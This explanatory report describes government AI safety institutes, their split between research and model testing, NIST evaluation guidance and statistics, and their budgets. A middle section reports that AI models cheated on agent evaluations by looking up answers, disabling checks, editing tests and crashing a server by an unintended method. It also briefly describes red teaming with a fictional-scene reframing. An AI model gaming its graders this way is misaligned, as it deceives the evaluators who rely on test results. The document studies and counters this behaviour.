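# How government AI safety institutes balance scientific research and practical testing

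## What government AI safety institutes are and what they are asked to do

An AI safety institute is a state-backed technical body that studies the risks of advanced artificial intelligence and tests particular AI systems. The United Kingdom and the United States announced the first two in November 2023. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, count ten countries besides the United Kingdom that now have one, including the United States. Not all of these bodies are called AI safety institutes, and the British and American ones have dropped the name, but it remains the usual term.

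Most institutes do research that should apply to AI systems in general, and they also test individual models to help governments or developers make decisions about them. Both kinds of work need the same scarce specialists and access to the companies' models, so a government that asks for more of one may get less of the other.

### Why governments created them in 2023

Surprise at ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in November 2022, prompted the British government to create its AI Safety Institute. Michelle Donelan, the technology secretary, called the release "a Sputnik moment for humanity" in her foreword to the institute's founding paper, *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, 2023). In April 2023 the government announced a Foundation Model Taskforce, with an initial £100 million, to focus its work on the most advanced models, and in September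 it renamed the group the Frontier AI Taskforce. On 1 and 2 November the government hosted the first major international summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park, and that month it turned the taskforce into the AI Safety Institute.

The United States announced its own AI Safety Institute in the same month. The institute is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement and standards agency.

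The British department gave several reasons why a state should do this work itself. Most testing of the most advanced models took place inside the companies that built them, and nobody outside could verify the results. Developers followed no common quality standard. Ministers could not write good rules for a technology that their officials did not understand. The department also argued that only governments can run tests that bear on national security, because these tests require very sensitive knowledge. For example, testers need to know how a weapon is built to judge whether a model's advice on building one is sound.

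This last argument is strongest for classified work, but private firms have been useful partners elsewhere. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) reports that in October 2026 Scale AI published a chemistry test it had developed with the American institute. The government chose the subject and contributed its knowledge of the risks, while Scale had the capacity to build the test.

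### The basic terms

The governments at Bletchley were mainly worried about "frontier" AI models, which are general-purpose models at or near the highest capability available at the time. OpenAI's GPT-4 was a frontier model when the delegates met in 2023, but it is not one now. The Bletchley Declaration, which the governments signed, also covered some narrow systems with dangerous abilities and singled out cybersecurity and biotechnology as areas of special concern.

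An evaluation is a thorough assessment of the properties of an AI system that matter for safety, such as what it can do and how it tends to behave. For example, Scale's DualChem test uses 600 questions to measure how much a model would help a user with chemistry that could serve a good or a bad purpose.

Safeguards are measures that stop a model from giving harmful help, such as a filter that blocks a chatbot's draft answer if it contains instructions for making a nerve agent. They need to be tested separately from the model's abilities, because a more capable model doesn't necessarily have stronger safeguards. When Scale ran DualChem on roughly 30 frontier models, even models that recognised a question as potentially dangerous usually answered it. FedScoop quotes Madhu Sehwag, Scale's research lead, as saying this finding was the most surprising.

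In red teaming, people act as attackers and try to make a system fail. If a model refuses to give a poison recipe, a tester might ask for it again as part of a scene in a crime novel and record whether the model complies. Red teaming overlaps with evaluation. For example, the British department's plans for evaluating safeguards included both automated and hand-devised attacks on complete AI systems.

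Pre-deployment testing means testing a model before its developer releases it. For example, a company might give an institute's staff access to a new model some weeks before launch so they can measure how well it breaks into computer networks while there is still time to strengthen the safeguards. Unless a law requires it, this access is voluntary, and the developer can withdraw it.

### How an institute differs from a regulator, a university and a company's safety team

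The British department decided from the start that its institute would not be a regulator and could not forbid a product or fine its maker. The institute would not declare any system "safe" or bear responsibility for a decision to release one. Its test results were meant to serve as an early warning, and governments and companies could decide whether to act on it.

*Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report published by ABC News, draws a comparison with car safety. The American road safety agency crashes cars into walls, publishes the data and sets national standards. An AI safety institute can test a model and publish the results, but it cannot impose standards on the developer, and the developer may decline to provide the model.

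Institutes are harder to distinguish from university departments. Both do research and publish papers, and in some countries a university houses the institute. But academics mostly choose their own questions and work with models already on the market, while an institute answers to a government that needs advice, and its staff may see unreleased models and secret information. The British department told its institute to concentrate on research that academia and industry could not do or were not doing. The institute, now called the AI Security Institute, describes itself as a research organisation inside government and also funds research elsewhere with more than £15 million in grants.

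A company's own safety team usually knows the model better than any outsider can. But the team works for the people who profit from the launch, and the company decides how much of the team's findings to publish. An institute adds an outside view free of commercial pressure, though its independence is limited because it needs the company's goodwill to see the model at all. The British institute considers its close collaboration with AI companies a strength because it provides "privileged access" to how they develop their models. Critics of the first institutes saw the same closeness as a danger to the institutes' impartiality.

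### The institutes as they looked in October 2024

*Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* (Araujo, Fort and Guest, 2024) defines the "first wave" as the British and American institutes and the one Japan established in February 2024. All three were technical bodies inside government with a mandate for the safety of advanced AI. They had no general responsibility for AI policy and no regulatory powers. The paper defends this narrow mandate, arguing that AI will affect every sector and that the agencies already overseeing each sector are better placed to deal with most of the consequences. It also argues that the most advanced models change so fast that a government needs a dedicated body to keep up with them.

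Araujo and his co-authors put evaluations at the centre of the institutes' work and grouped that work into three functions:

- Research, which was mostly empirical and aimed at practical problems. It covered evaluations, more basic work on AI safety, and efforts to build up the field.
- Standards, meaning guidelines and protocols that influence how companies and public bodies behave. The Japanese and American institutes helped to develop standardised procedures that nobody had to follow. In the European Union, such work fed into binding regulation.
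- Cooperation, in which the institutes connect governments with industry and with one another. One example is the international scientific report on AI risks commissioned after Bletchley, with the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio in the chair and its secretariat in the British institute.

The British founding paper also lists three functions, but different ones: evaluations, foundational research and the exchange of information. The two lists imply different relations between research and testing. For Araujo and colleagues, evaluation is a shared activity that research, standards and cooperation all support, and much of the research is meant to improve the tests. The British department justified foundational research separately, warning that evaluations may have "fundamental limitations" as a way of assessing risk and that governing AI well takes more than risk assessment. On that view, an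 institute needs to do foundational research even if its tests are good.

The department intended the research to be broad. Its examples included tools that regulators could soon use, such as ways of checking training data for bias; research on evaluation itself, including the problem that testers can underestimate what a model can do; and exploratory work, which companies might neglect, on safer AI systems.

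Several other bodies resembled the first-wave institutes but did not quite fit the group. The EU AI Office had a safety unit and evaluated general-purpose models, but it also regulated the whole European AI market. Singapore had given the role to an existing body, the Digital Trust Centre. Canada had announced an institute but published little about it, and France's AI Evaluation Center was part of a national policy that put more weight on innovation. China had an AI Safety Network, but the authors found its links to government too weak to consider it equivalent. They expected that a second wave, with more interest in the benefits of AI, might appeal to developing countries, citing the debate then under way in India.

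The institute model has drawn three complaints. Some analysts thought the institutes were too specialised and neglected questions such as fairness or national competitiveness. Others thought they duplicated the work of existing standards bodies. The third complaint was that they were too close to industry.

### What has changed since

The UK government renamed its body the AI Security Institute in February 2025, and the American institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025. *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'* (Compton, 2026) reports that President Donald Trump signed an order on 29 September 2026 making "Super Intelligence" the federal government's preferred term for AI. By 12 October the centre had been renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), the name used that day in Reuters'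 *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026).

Both bodies have also moved closer to the head of government. In July 2026 the British prime minister broke up the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. The Cabinet Office's *Machinery of Government changes* (2026) lists responsibility for the institute among the functions due to move to the centre of government. In September the Cabinet Office announced a senior appointment at the institute, in *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026). But the institute's website still named the old department as its home at the end of November, when its directors published their *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026). The American centre remains part of the Commerce Department, but two former government officials told the Associated Press that its officials have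 begun to report informally to a White House office.

The American centre's tasks have changed considerably since 2024. NIST's official description, *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, still includes evaluations, voluntary standards and collaborative research. The evaluations are to focus on "demonstrable risks", such as those from cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons. But the centre must also compare American AI systems with those of adversaries and look for hidden weaknesses in the latter. Its international role has changed from cooperation to representing American interests, which includes guarding against foreign regulation that Washington considers burdensome. NIST also continues to work on methods, and is taking public comments until 22 February 2027 on draft practices for measuring "uplift", the extra help a person gets from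 an AI system.

The British list has changed less. In 2023 the department planned early evaluations of misuse by criminals and other malicious actors, harm to society, the strength of safeguards, and the possibility that people lose control of advanced systems. By mid-2026 the institute's examples of its research still covered misuse, safeguards and loss of control. They also included the use of AI to sway people's views and the resilience of society as AI spreads, but not bias and discrimination, which the department had named in 2023.

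The table lists the institutes' names and legal positions. The British and American rows describe them as of November 2026. The other rows describe them as of October 2024, when Araujo and colleagues published their survey, and show how those bodies began. South Korea, India and Australia had no institute in that survey and set theirs up later.

| Country or union | Name | Host body | Founding date | Legal power over developers | Position as of |
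|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | AI Security Institute | Cabinet Office (transfer announced July 2026) | November 2023 | None | November 2026 |
| United States | Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) | NIST, in the Commerce Department | November 2023 | None; voluntary agreements | November 2026 |
| Japan | AI Safety Institute | Council for Science, Technology and Innovation | February 2024 | None | October 2024 |
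| European Union | AI Office | European Commission | Early 2024 | Yes, under the EU AI Act | October 2024 |
| Singapore | Digital Trust Centre | An existing government body, given a new role | Designated in May 2024 | Unclear | October 2024 |
| Canada | AI Safety Institute | Unclear | Announced in 2024 | Unclear | October 2024 |
| France | AI Evaluation Center | Unclear | By 2024 | Unclear | October 2024 |

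The British and American bodies have changed names and hosts, but they have no more power over developers than they had at the start. The British institute cannot compel a company to share a model, and Cavanaugh and Camilleri note that only legislation could change this. In autumn 2026 the British institute's early access to new models lapsed for 17 days after the White House asked American companies to hold them back. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reports that a committee of the House of Representatives advanced a bill in June 2026 that would establish the American centre in law and authorise its funding. Until such a bill passes, an administration can rename the centre or change its tasks without asking Congress.

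## Fundamental research, applied testing and the science of evaluation

The standard guide for separating research from other technical work is the OECD's *Frascati Manual 2015* (2015), which statisticians use to measure how much a country spends on research. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, distinguishes three types of research and development:

- Basic research seeks new knowledge of the foundations of phenomena, with no particular use in view. A study of how language models store facts would qualify.
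- Applied research also seeks new knowledge, but for a specific practical aim, such as detecting when a model hides what it knows.
- Experimental development draws on existing knowledge, and adds to it, in order to make or improve a product or process. An engineer who turns the detection method into a working monitor is doing experimental development.

To count as research, work must be novel, creative, systematic and uncertain in its outcome, and other people must be able to use or reproduce the results. Routine tests don't qualify, even when researchers carry them out. A blood test at a medical check-up is not research, but a special programme of blood tests on patients taking a new drug is. The OECD applies the same rule to public laboratories that check products against standards. Their staff are doing research when they devise a new or much better way to test, but not when they carry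 out ordinary testing and benchmarking. By this rule, an institute is testing when it puts an existing set of chemistry questions to a new chatbot, and doing research when it works out how to write better questions.

The work of AI safety institutes fits a slightly different division. Fundamental research seeks general knowledge about AI risks or protections, so it includes both basic and applied research in the OECD's sense. Applied testing measures a particular AI system to inform a decision about it, and is not applied research despite the similar name.

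Evaluation science, the study of how to measure AI systems validly, lies between fundamental research and applied testing. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), by institutes from nine countries and the European Union in the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, describes two kinds of validity. A test has construct validity if it measures the concept it is meant to measure, and external validity if its results hold outside the test. A multiple-choice biology exam might accurately measure what a model knows but poorly predict how much the model would help someone in a laboratory.

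### Research that seeks both understanding and use

The belief that research and practical work should be kept apart has a long history in science policy. Stokes, in *Completing the Bush Model*, traces its modern form to Vannevar Bush, who led American scientific work during the Second World War. In his 1945 report *Science, the Endless Frontier*, Bush wrote that scientists do basic research without thought of practical ends. He also believed that applied research would drive out pure research in any organisation that mixed them. An institute that studies AI risks and also tests models for ministers mixes the two in the way that worried him.

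In *Pasteur's Quadrant* (1997), the Princeton politics professor Donald Stokes argued that Bush had set up a false choice. Stokes sorted research by whether it seeks fundamental understanding and, separately, by whether a practical use motivates it.

| | No use in view | Use in view |
|---|---|---|
| Seeks fundamental understanding | Pure basic research (Niels Bohr) | Use-inspired basic research (Louis Pasteur) |
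| Does not seek fundamental understanding | Stokes gave this box no name | Pure applied research (Thomas Edison) |

Bohr wanted to know how the atom was built and had no immediate application in mind. Pasteur wanted to understand disease fundamentally, but he also wanted to save silkworms, stop milk from spoiling and treat rabies, and his work founded microbiology. Edison wanted to sell electric light. When he heated a filament in a vacuum and saw an effect he couldn't explain, he recorded it in his notebook and carried on with the lamp. Stokes repeats a historian's remark that Edison might have shared a Nobel Prize for discovering the electron if he had considered what the effect meant.

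Evaluation science belongs with Pasteur's work, because its practitioners want to understand measurement and also need better tests. Applied testing is closest to Edison's work, although, unlike Edison, a tester who runs an existing benchmark is not inventing anything. The notebook story illustrates a hazard for testers, who may see something odd in a model's behaviour a few days before a launch and have no time to follow it up.

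*RIP*, an article in *Issues in Science and Technology* that calls for an end to the division between basic and applied research, makes two objections to Stokes. He kept the old vocabulary of "basic" and "applied", and he classified research by the researcher's motives at the time, which reveal little about where the work leads. The article traces six Nobel Prizes in physics, from the transistor to optical fibre, and shows that discoveries and inventions repeatedly made each other possible. The second objection matters more for AI safety institutes, because an outsider can rarely check what a government scientist hoped to achieve, and most institute staff would say that they want both understanding and use.

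### Four questions for classifying an institute's work

Outsiders can more easily answer four other questions, which draw on OECD criteria for statisticians. The OECD tells statisticians to ask how widely a project's results could apply and how soon anyone could use them. It also expects basic researchers to have some freedom to set their own goals, and it does not count knowledge that stays in the researchers' heads.

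| Question | Typical answer for fundamental research | Typical answer for applied testing |
|---|---|---|
| Does the work make a general claim or judge one system? | It makes a general claim | It judges one system, or compares a few |
| Who chose the question? | The researchers, within a broad remit | Someone who has a decision to make, such as a minister or a developer |
| What deadline applies? | One that the researchers can usually move | The date of the decision, often a product launch |
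| Can the institute publish the work? | Usually | Often only in part, because of company secrets or security |

The first question should decide the classification, and the other three help to explain why the two kinds of work are hard to combine. A secret study can still be fundamental research. The OECD accepts that governments sometimes restrict basic research for national security, and an institute might have to withhold a general study of how chatbots help people to make pathogens. Likewise, a report on one chatbot is still a test result even if the institute publishes it. A general study that a minister orders and wants within days will be rushed, but it is still research.

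Clinical trials show that the line between research and applied testing is partly a convention. A trial resembles applied testing, because it tests one drug so that a regulator can decide whether to allow it, but the OECD counts the first three phases as research and development to make countries' figures comparable. It counts the fourth phase, which follows approval, only if that phase brings a further scientific advance. A government could cite this precedent to report all its pre-deployment testing of AI models as research spending. Its accounts would then not show how much general knowledge the institute was producing.

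A single project can also contain both kinds of work. Writing the questions for the DualChem chemistry test, for example, was evaluation science, while using them to decide whether one new model needs stronger safeguards would be applied testing. Scale AI found that recognising a danger rarely stopped a model from answering, which is a general claim about current models. The OECD recommends classifying research project by project, and sometimes dividing a project further, because the same staff in the same unit often do several types of research.

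### The search for cheating in old tests

In late 2025 the US centre searched the transcripts of its past agent evaluations for cheating, according to two of its researchers, Hamin and Edelman. In an agent evaluation, a model uses tools over many steps to complete a task, such as finding and fixing a bug in a program. The transcript records each command the model gave and what happened next.

Earlier findings by other testers gave the centre reason to look for cheating, and NIST's *AI models can cheat on evaluations?* lists several of them. Scale AI had caught models looking up benchmark answers online, and their performance fell by about 15% when Scale blocked a website that hosted many of the benchmarks. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University and the AI company Anthropic had built "impossible" versions of common benchmarks to measure cheating. Some leading models cheated on most of them,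 and more capable models generally cheated more.

Hamin and Edelman count it as cheating when a model exploits a gap between what a task is meant to measure and how the evaluators have implemented it, even if the model breaks no explicit rule and does not understand that it is doing anything wrong. NIST explains that only the evaluator's intention matters, because the purpose is to find out whether the test measured the right thing. The researchers divided cheating into "solution contamination", in which a model obtains information that gives away the answer, and "grader gaming", in which it satisfies the automatic scoring system without doing the task.

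NIST's *Using transcript review tools to find cheating at scale* describes how the centre used language models as reviewers because there were too many transcripts for people to read. Each reviewer received a transcript, the original score, the intended solution, and a list of known ways to cheat on that benchmark, with examples of what to flag and what to ignore. It reported any suspected cheating and rated its confidence from 1 to 10. The centre averaged the reviewers' ratings and kept cases that scored 5 or more. Human reviewers then checked every case of successful cheating that the centre reported.

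| Benchmark | Task | How models cheated | Share of logs with a successful cheat (lower bound) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cybench | Find a secret string by solving a hacking puzzle | Found the string or a walkthrough online | 0.3% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Fix a bug from a real software project | Read a later version of the code, which contained the fix | 0.1% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Fix a bug from a real software project | Disabled a check or wrote code that only suited the tests | 0.2% |
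| CVE-Bench, the centre's internal version | Attack a server through a specified vulnerability | Crashed the server by another method | 4.8% |

The cheating was spread unevenly, which these averages don't show. NIST's *Examples of cheating in CAISI's agent evaluations* shows that several models found the same loopholes in particular CVE-Bench tasks, of which there were only 15. In one task, OpenAI's GPT-4o was supposed to write a request that would put the server in an endless loop. Instead, it sent the server an endless stream of random data until the server stopped responding, and the scoring system checked only whether the server had stopped responding. On SWE-bench Verified, all five cases of grader gaming came from one model, OpenAI's o4-mini.

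Failed attempts were much more common. All 14 models in one part of the search tried to guess a Cybench string at least once, and none guessed correctly. Some models edited the tests used to score their code, but the scoring system restored the originals before running them.

The percentages are a poor basis for ranking models. The centre had collected the transcripts for other purposes, so some models had made more attempts than others, and the reviewers may have missed cases. The models are also old now. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) has since reported that every model it tested for this behaviour tried to cheat.

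Hamin and Edelman recommended that evaluators review transcripts for cheating, with help from AI tools, and that they close loopholes and state the rules clearly in the instructions. They also recommended that benchmark designers specify what an agent may use, such as the internet, so that different testers run the same test. This last recommendation came from the centre's discovery that it had been running SWE-bench Verified with internet access while other evaluators ran it without. It learned this only by reading transcripts that the others had posted.

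NIST's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating* reports that the centre now runs its coding tests offline. In its cyber tests, models can still install software and visit approved websites, because human security researchers do so too and a complete ban might make a model look less capable than it is. The centre also rewrote its CVE-Bench instructions. Models may now download the target's source code, but crashing the server without using the specified vulnerability counts as a failure.

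The search was evaluation science by the four questions. Its data came from tests of particular models, but the researchers drew conclusions about agent evaluations in general, had no product launch deadline and published their findings. The work required a stock of old transcripts, so the centre's routine testing had some unplanned research value.

### Draft guidance on benchmarks: NIST AI 800-2

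On 30 January 2026 NIST published a draft of NIST AI 800-2, a guide to testing language models with automated benchmarks. A benchmark is a set of tasks with a scoring method, and an automated one doesn't need a person to mark each answer. The guidance is voluntary and mainly for technical staff at organisations that build, use or test AI systems. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* invited comments until 31 March.

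The draft follows the order of an evaluation. Evaluators first define what they want to find out and choose suitable benchmarks. They then design and run the procedure, track the results and look for bugs. Finally, they analyse the results, share the details and qualify their claims. NIST based these practices on the centre's experience of testing frontier models with American companies and on measurement research at NIST and elsewhere.

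Whether writing such a guide counts as research depends on how much of it is new. In a close parallel, the OECD says that adding lessons from everyday maintenance to an aircraft's maintenance manual can count as research, provided it is part of a research project. NIST's draft makes general claims about good testing and does not evaluate any particular model, so it falls under evaluation science. But NIST was unsure how much of the draft was new, and asked the public which practices were established and which were only emerging.

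The most detailed criticism came from researchers at Princeton University, whose *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) welcomes the draft's structure but objects that it concentrates on capability, usually measured as accuracy, and gives too little attention to reliability. An agent that succeeds on 70% of its attempts might always fail on the same tasks, so users can avoid using it for those, or it might fail on different tasks each time, so users can't know when to trust it. A single benchmark run cannot distinguish between these cases.

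The researchers supported this with a study of 14 frontier models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, in which they ran each task five times. They measured four aspects of reliability:

- Consistency is whether an agent does the same thing when it gets the same task again.
- Robustness is whether it copes with changed conditions, such as a reworded instruction or a tool that stops responding.
- Predictability is whether it can tell when it is likely to fail.
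- Safety, in their narrow sense, is whether it keeps to set limits and how much harm results when it doesn't.

Accuracy rose steadily in models released between early 2024 and late 2025, but an overall score for the first three aspects barely improved. The researchers also found that errors in answer keys distort some of these measures more than accuracy. An agent that is confident and correct looks overconfident if the key is wrong. When the team removed tasks with known grading errors from a customer service benchmark, predictability scores rose for almost every agent.

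Princeton University researchers asked NIST to make repeated runs a basic requirement. The draft had treated them as a setting that evaluators could adjust, with a trade-off between cost and certainty. The researchers also wanted evaluators to report worst cases, since an agent that once deletes a company's database may be less acceptable than one that often puts its answers in the wrong format. They were promoting their own framework and described their findings, based on only a few benchmarks, as preliminary. Still, the case for repeated runs rests on basic statistics and does not depend on the framework.

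Other comments concerned the guide's scope. In their *Comment Letter on NIST Draft Guidance on Automated Benchmark Evaluations* (2026), civil rights and civil society groups praised NIST's work and hoped to see it expanded. The Box Commons' *Comment on NIST AI 800-2* (2026) recommends treating the safety of a model's behaviour as a separate subject, and points out that evaluation results increasingly reach insurers and others without technical training.

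The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science has based its own guide on the draft, and advises evaluators to run each item several times, report their uncertainty and watch for cheating. NIST (2026) followed in August with TEVV-Athlon, a broader framework for assessing the real-world effects of AI systems.

### Two kinds of accuracy: NIST AI 800-3

In February 2026 NIST published a more technical report on what a benchmark score means, *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (NIST AI 800-3; Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey et al., 2026). It starts from an ambiguity in how results are usually reported. If a model answers 80% of a benchmark's questions correctly, the figure could describe its performance on those questions alone, which the report calls benchmark accuracy. Or it could estimate how well the model would do on all the questions of that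 kind that someone might have written, which the report calls generalized accuracy.

The estimates of benchmark accuracy and generalized accuracy may be equal, but their uncertainty differs. Benchmark accuracy covers a fixed set of questions, so the only uncertainty comes from the model, which may answer the same question correctly on one run and wrongly on the next. Generalized accuracy has the added uncertainty that a different set of questions might have been easier or harder for that model.

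Many evaluators calculate one margin of error without specifying whether it applies to benchmark accuracy or generalized accuracy. The usual method is to divide the standard deviation of the scores across questions by the square root of the number of questions. According to NIST's summary of the report, this margin is valid for generalized accuracy but too wide for benchmark accuracy.

Keller and colleagues propose another method, the generalized linear mixed model. Statisticians in other fields use it often, but few AI evaluators do. A simple version gives each AI model an ability, a, and each question a difficulty, d. If p is the probability of a correct answer, then

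log(p / (1 − p)) = a − d

When ability and difficulty are equal, p is 50%. It falls to about 27% if the question is one unit harder and to about 12% if it is two units harder. The method is "linear" because a and d enter as a simple difference, and "generalized" because that difference determines the logarithm of the odds rather than the probability. It is "mixed" because it treats abilities as fixed and difficulties as random draws from a larger population of questions. An evaluator can estimate how the difficulties vary and then average p over the whole population, which gives the generalized accuracy.

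The paper applies the new method to simulated data and to results from 22 frontier models on three well-known benchmarks: GPQA-Diamond (hard science questions), BIG-Bench Hard (reasoning tasks) and Global-MMLU Lite (questions in several languages). The method's estimates of generalized accuracy were similar to simple averages but had narrower margins of error. On GPQA-Diamond, some pairs of models differed significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy, which means that one model was better on those questions, but the evidence did not show that it was better at such questions in general.

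The method gives narrower margins but relies on more assumptions about the data. If difficulties follow a very different pattern from the one the evaluator assumes, the margins may be wrong. NIST notes that the method also provides some ways to check these assumptions, and that the checks can expose faults in a benchmark.

The difficulty estimates showed that chemistry questions in GPQA-Diamond were particularly hard for the 22 models. The question writers' own difficulty labels were only weakly related to these estimates. Either different questions are hard for people and for models, or the labels were inaccurate.

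The method also separates variation in scores between questions from variation across repeated attempts at the same question. Models in the study averaged roughly 83% on two tasks from BIG-Bench Hard, one made up of word problems about small tables and the other asking whether logical arguments were valid. On the table problems, the models were more consistent when they saw the same question again, but their scores differed more from one question to another. The reverse was true on the logic problems. The Princeton researchers wanted evaluators to report this distinction, which the average score doesn't show.

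The study used 22 commercial models, but like the search for cheating, it is evaluation science because its conclusions are about how to analyse tests. NIST noted that naming a model did not imply a recommendation.

### What the difference means for a claim about safety

An example with invented numbers shows how large the gap can be. Suppose an institute sends a model 100 dangerous requests, 10 times each. The model refuses 90% of the time on half of the requests and 10% of the time on the other half, or 50% overall.

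The variance between requests is 0.16, because each request's refusal rate is 0.4 away from the average and 0.4² = 0.16. The variance within requests is 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09. The standard error, which measures how far an estimate is likely to be from the true value, depends on the question:

- For these 100 requests, it is √(0.09/1000) ≈ 0.9 percentage points, because only the model's inconsistency matters and there are 1,000 attempts to average over.
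- For requests of this kind in general, it is √(0.16/100 + 0.09/1000) ≈ 4.1 points, because the 100 requests are only a sample.

An approximate 95% confidence interval extends about two standard errors on each side of the estimate. It runs from about 48% to 52% for the fixed set and from about 42% to 58% for requests in general.

More repetitions would hardly narrow the second interval. Even with unlimited runs of the same 100 requests, the standard error would be 4.0 points. With 400 requests, it would fall to about 2.1. An institute that wants to make a general claim should therefore write more requests, which is slow work for specialists. If it cares only about a fixed set, it can run that set again.

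Suppose a second model refuses 54% of the time, with about the same variances. On these 100 requests, the difference of 4 points is about three times its standard error of 1.3 points, so the second model almost certainly does refuse more of them. The strength of the evidence that it refuses more requests of this kind in general depends on how closely the two models' refusal rates are correlated across requests. If the correlation is 0.8, the standard error of the difference is about 2.9 points. The gap is then only 1.4 standard errors, which is too little to rule out chance. A developer could truthfully advertise the higher score, but a minister would not have enough evidence to conclude that the second model was safer.

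Better statistics alone cannot settle the matter. Generalized accuracy covers only questions similar to those in the benchmark, and attackers may ask for help in ways the benchmark's writers never imagined. Attackers can also choose the requests that work best and repeat them. The first model in the example refuses half of the requests 90% of the time. If each attempt is independent, someone who makes one of those requests ten times has a 65% chance of getting at least one answer.

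## Whether research and testing compete for staff, money and time

For an AI safety institute, Vannevar Bush's worry that applied research would drive out pure research becomes an argument in four steps:

1. The same few specialists do both the research and the testing.
2. Testers must finish before a developer releases the model, while researchers can usually move their deadlines.
3. People put off work without a deadline in order to finish work that has one.
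4. An institute that doesn't reserve staff and money for research will therefore turn into a testing service.

Official budgets and headcounts don't separate research from testing, so we can't tell from them whether the two compete for staff, money and time. They do show how much spare capacity each institute has.

### How many specialists the institutes have

In June 2026 AISI had more than 100 technical staff. The American institute had around a dozen staff in 2024, according to Araujo and colleagues. If one test takes six specialists three weeks, or 18 person-weeks, and developers release 20 models a year that need testing, the tests would take 360 person-weeks a year. A dozen people who each work 45 weeks a year work 540 person-weeks in total, so testing would take two thirds of their time. With 100 people, it would take 8%.

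However, specialists aren't interchangeable. A chemist, for example, can't fill in for a hacker on a cyber test. AISI gives seven examples of its research areas, from cyber misuse to the resilience of society, and an even split would leave about 14 people in each, only slightly more than the American institute's whole staff in 2024. AISI's testers also do research. When it advertised for cyber security researchers, it included writing papers and explaining findings to non-technical readers among the job's duties.

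Security vetting narrows the pool of staff further. AISI can hire people of almost any nationality for technical roles and sponsor their visas, but the highest clearance usually requires at least ten years of residence in the United Kingdom. Not every role needs vetting, but the institute can assign only some of its staff to the most secret work.

The best objection to the claim that research and testing compete for staff is that the number of specialists isn't fixed, so a government with enough money can hire for both at once. Between October 2023 and February 2024, AISI hired 23 researchers and began pre-deployment testing.

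### Budgets, pay and computing

The two oldest institutes have very different budgets. Congress appropriated up to $10 million for the US centre for fiscal 2026, Roll Call reports. The Associated Press, in a November 2026 article published by ABC News, put this at about one eighth of the British institute's annual budget. That ratio is consistent with the annual report of DSIT, the British science department, which has set aside £240 million for the institute over four years, or £60 million a year. The institute's own figure of £66 million a year would make its budget almost nine times the American one.

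The table's dollar figures for Britain use the exchange rate in Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*, which valued £120 million at $161 million in October 2026.

| Institute | Reported funding | US dollars a year | Year of the funding figure | Staff | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK AISI | £66 million a year | $89 million | 2026 | More than 100 technical staff (2026) | AISI |
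| UK AISI | £240 million over four years | $80 million | 2026–27 to 2029–30 | As above | DSIT |
| US centre | Up to $10 million | $10 million | Fiscal 2026 | Around a dozen (2024) | Roll Call; Araujo and colleagues for staff |
| EU AI Office | €46.5 million to set it up | No yearly figure | 2024 | No figure | Araujo and colleagues |
| Canada's institute | C$50 million, period not given | No yearly figure | 2024 | No figure | Araujo and colleagues |
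| Singapore's Digital Trust Centre | $37 million to set it up | No yearly figure | 2022 | No figure | Araujo and colleagues |

The two leading institutes may both get larger budgets. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI* (2026) promises the British institute an additional £120 million, which would add £30 million a year if spread over the same four years. The House bill on the US centre would authorise $20 million a year from 2027 to 2032. Its sponsor, Jay Obernolte, considered this too little for all the centre's responsibilities. He proposed an amendment to raise it to $100 million, but withdrew it because nobody yet knew how much the centre needed. He also proposed and then withdrew the removal of a cap on the number of "critical technical experts" the centre could hire. If the cap stays, the centre may not be able to hire many more specialists, even with extra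 money.

The British institute, AISI, pays high salaries for public research. Tech Nation's *Cyber Security researcher*, a job advertisement, lists AISI salaries of £65,000 to £145,000, roughly half of which is a "technical talent allowance" on top of civil service pay. In August 2026 The Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI, offered research associates £45,505 to £51,465 and senior research associates up to £58,482. Cavanaugh and Camilleri note that private companies still pay more than AISI. AISI opened an office in San Francisco to be closer to the people it wanted to recruit, according to *AI Safety Institutes*, an essay on the OECD's AI website.

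The British institute probably has so few people in each field because few people both have the skills and will accept less than a company would pay them. The cost of salaries doesn't explain the shortage, since a hundred technical staff on the top salary would cost about £16.5 million a year with pension contributions, a quarter of the £66 million budget.

Research and testing both need computing power as well as people. AISI has priority access to more than £1.5 billion worth of computing in two national programmes, though this figure covers the whole facilities, not just the institute's share. MLex's *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns* (2026) reports the institute's advice to consider how much computing a test used when interpreting its estimate of a model's cyber risk. A model that fails to break into a network on a small computing budget might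 succeed if given longer. The institute warned that "the most informative evaluations may be expensive", so good testing can compete with research for computing even when software runs the tests.

### How long testers have before a release

Reports on private evaluators give an idea of the time available. The Substack writer miclchen, in *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, collected these periods from documents by developers and evaluators:

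| Model | Evaluator | Time for the work |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI agents can do | Three weeks |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max (November 2025) | METR | Two weeks |
| GPT-5.5 (April 2026) | SecureBio, a biosecurity group | Eight days |

The periods get shorter, but the evaluators and their tests differ, so three cases don't establish a trend.

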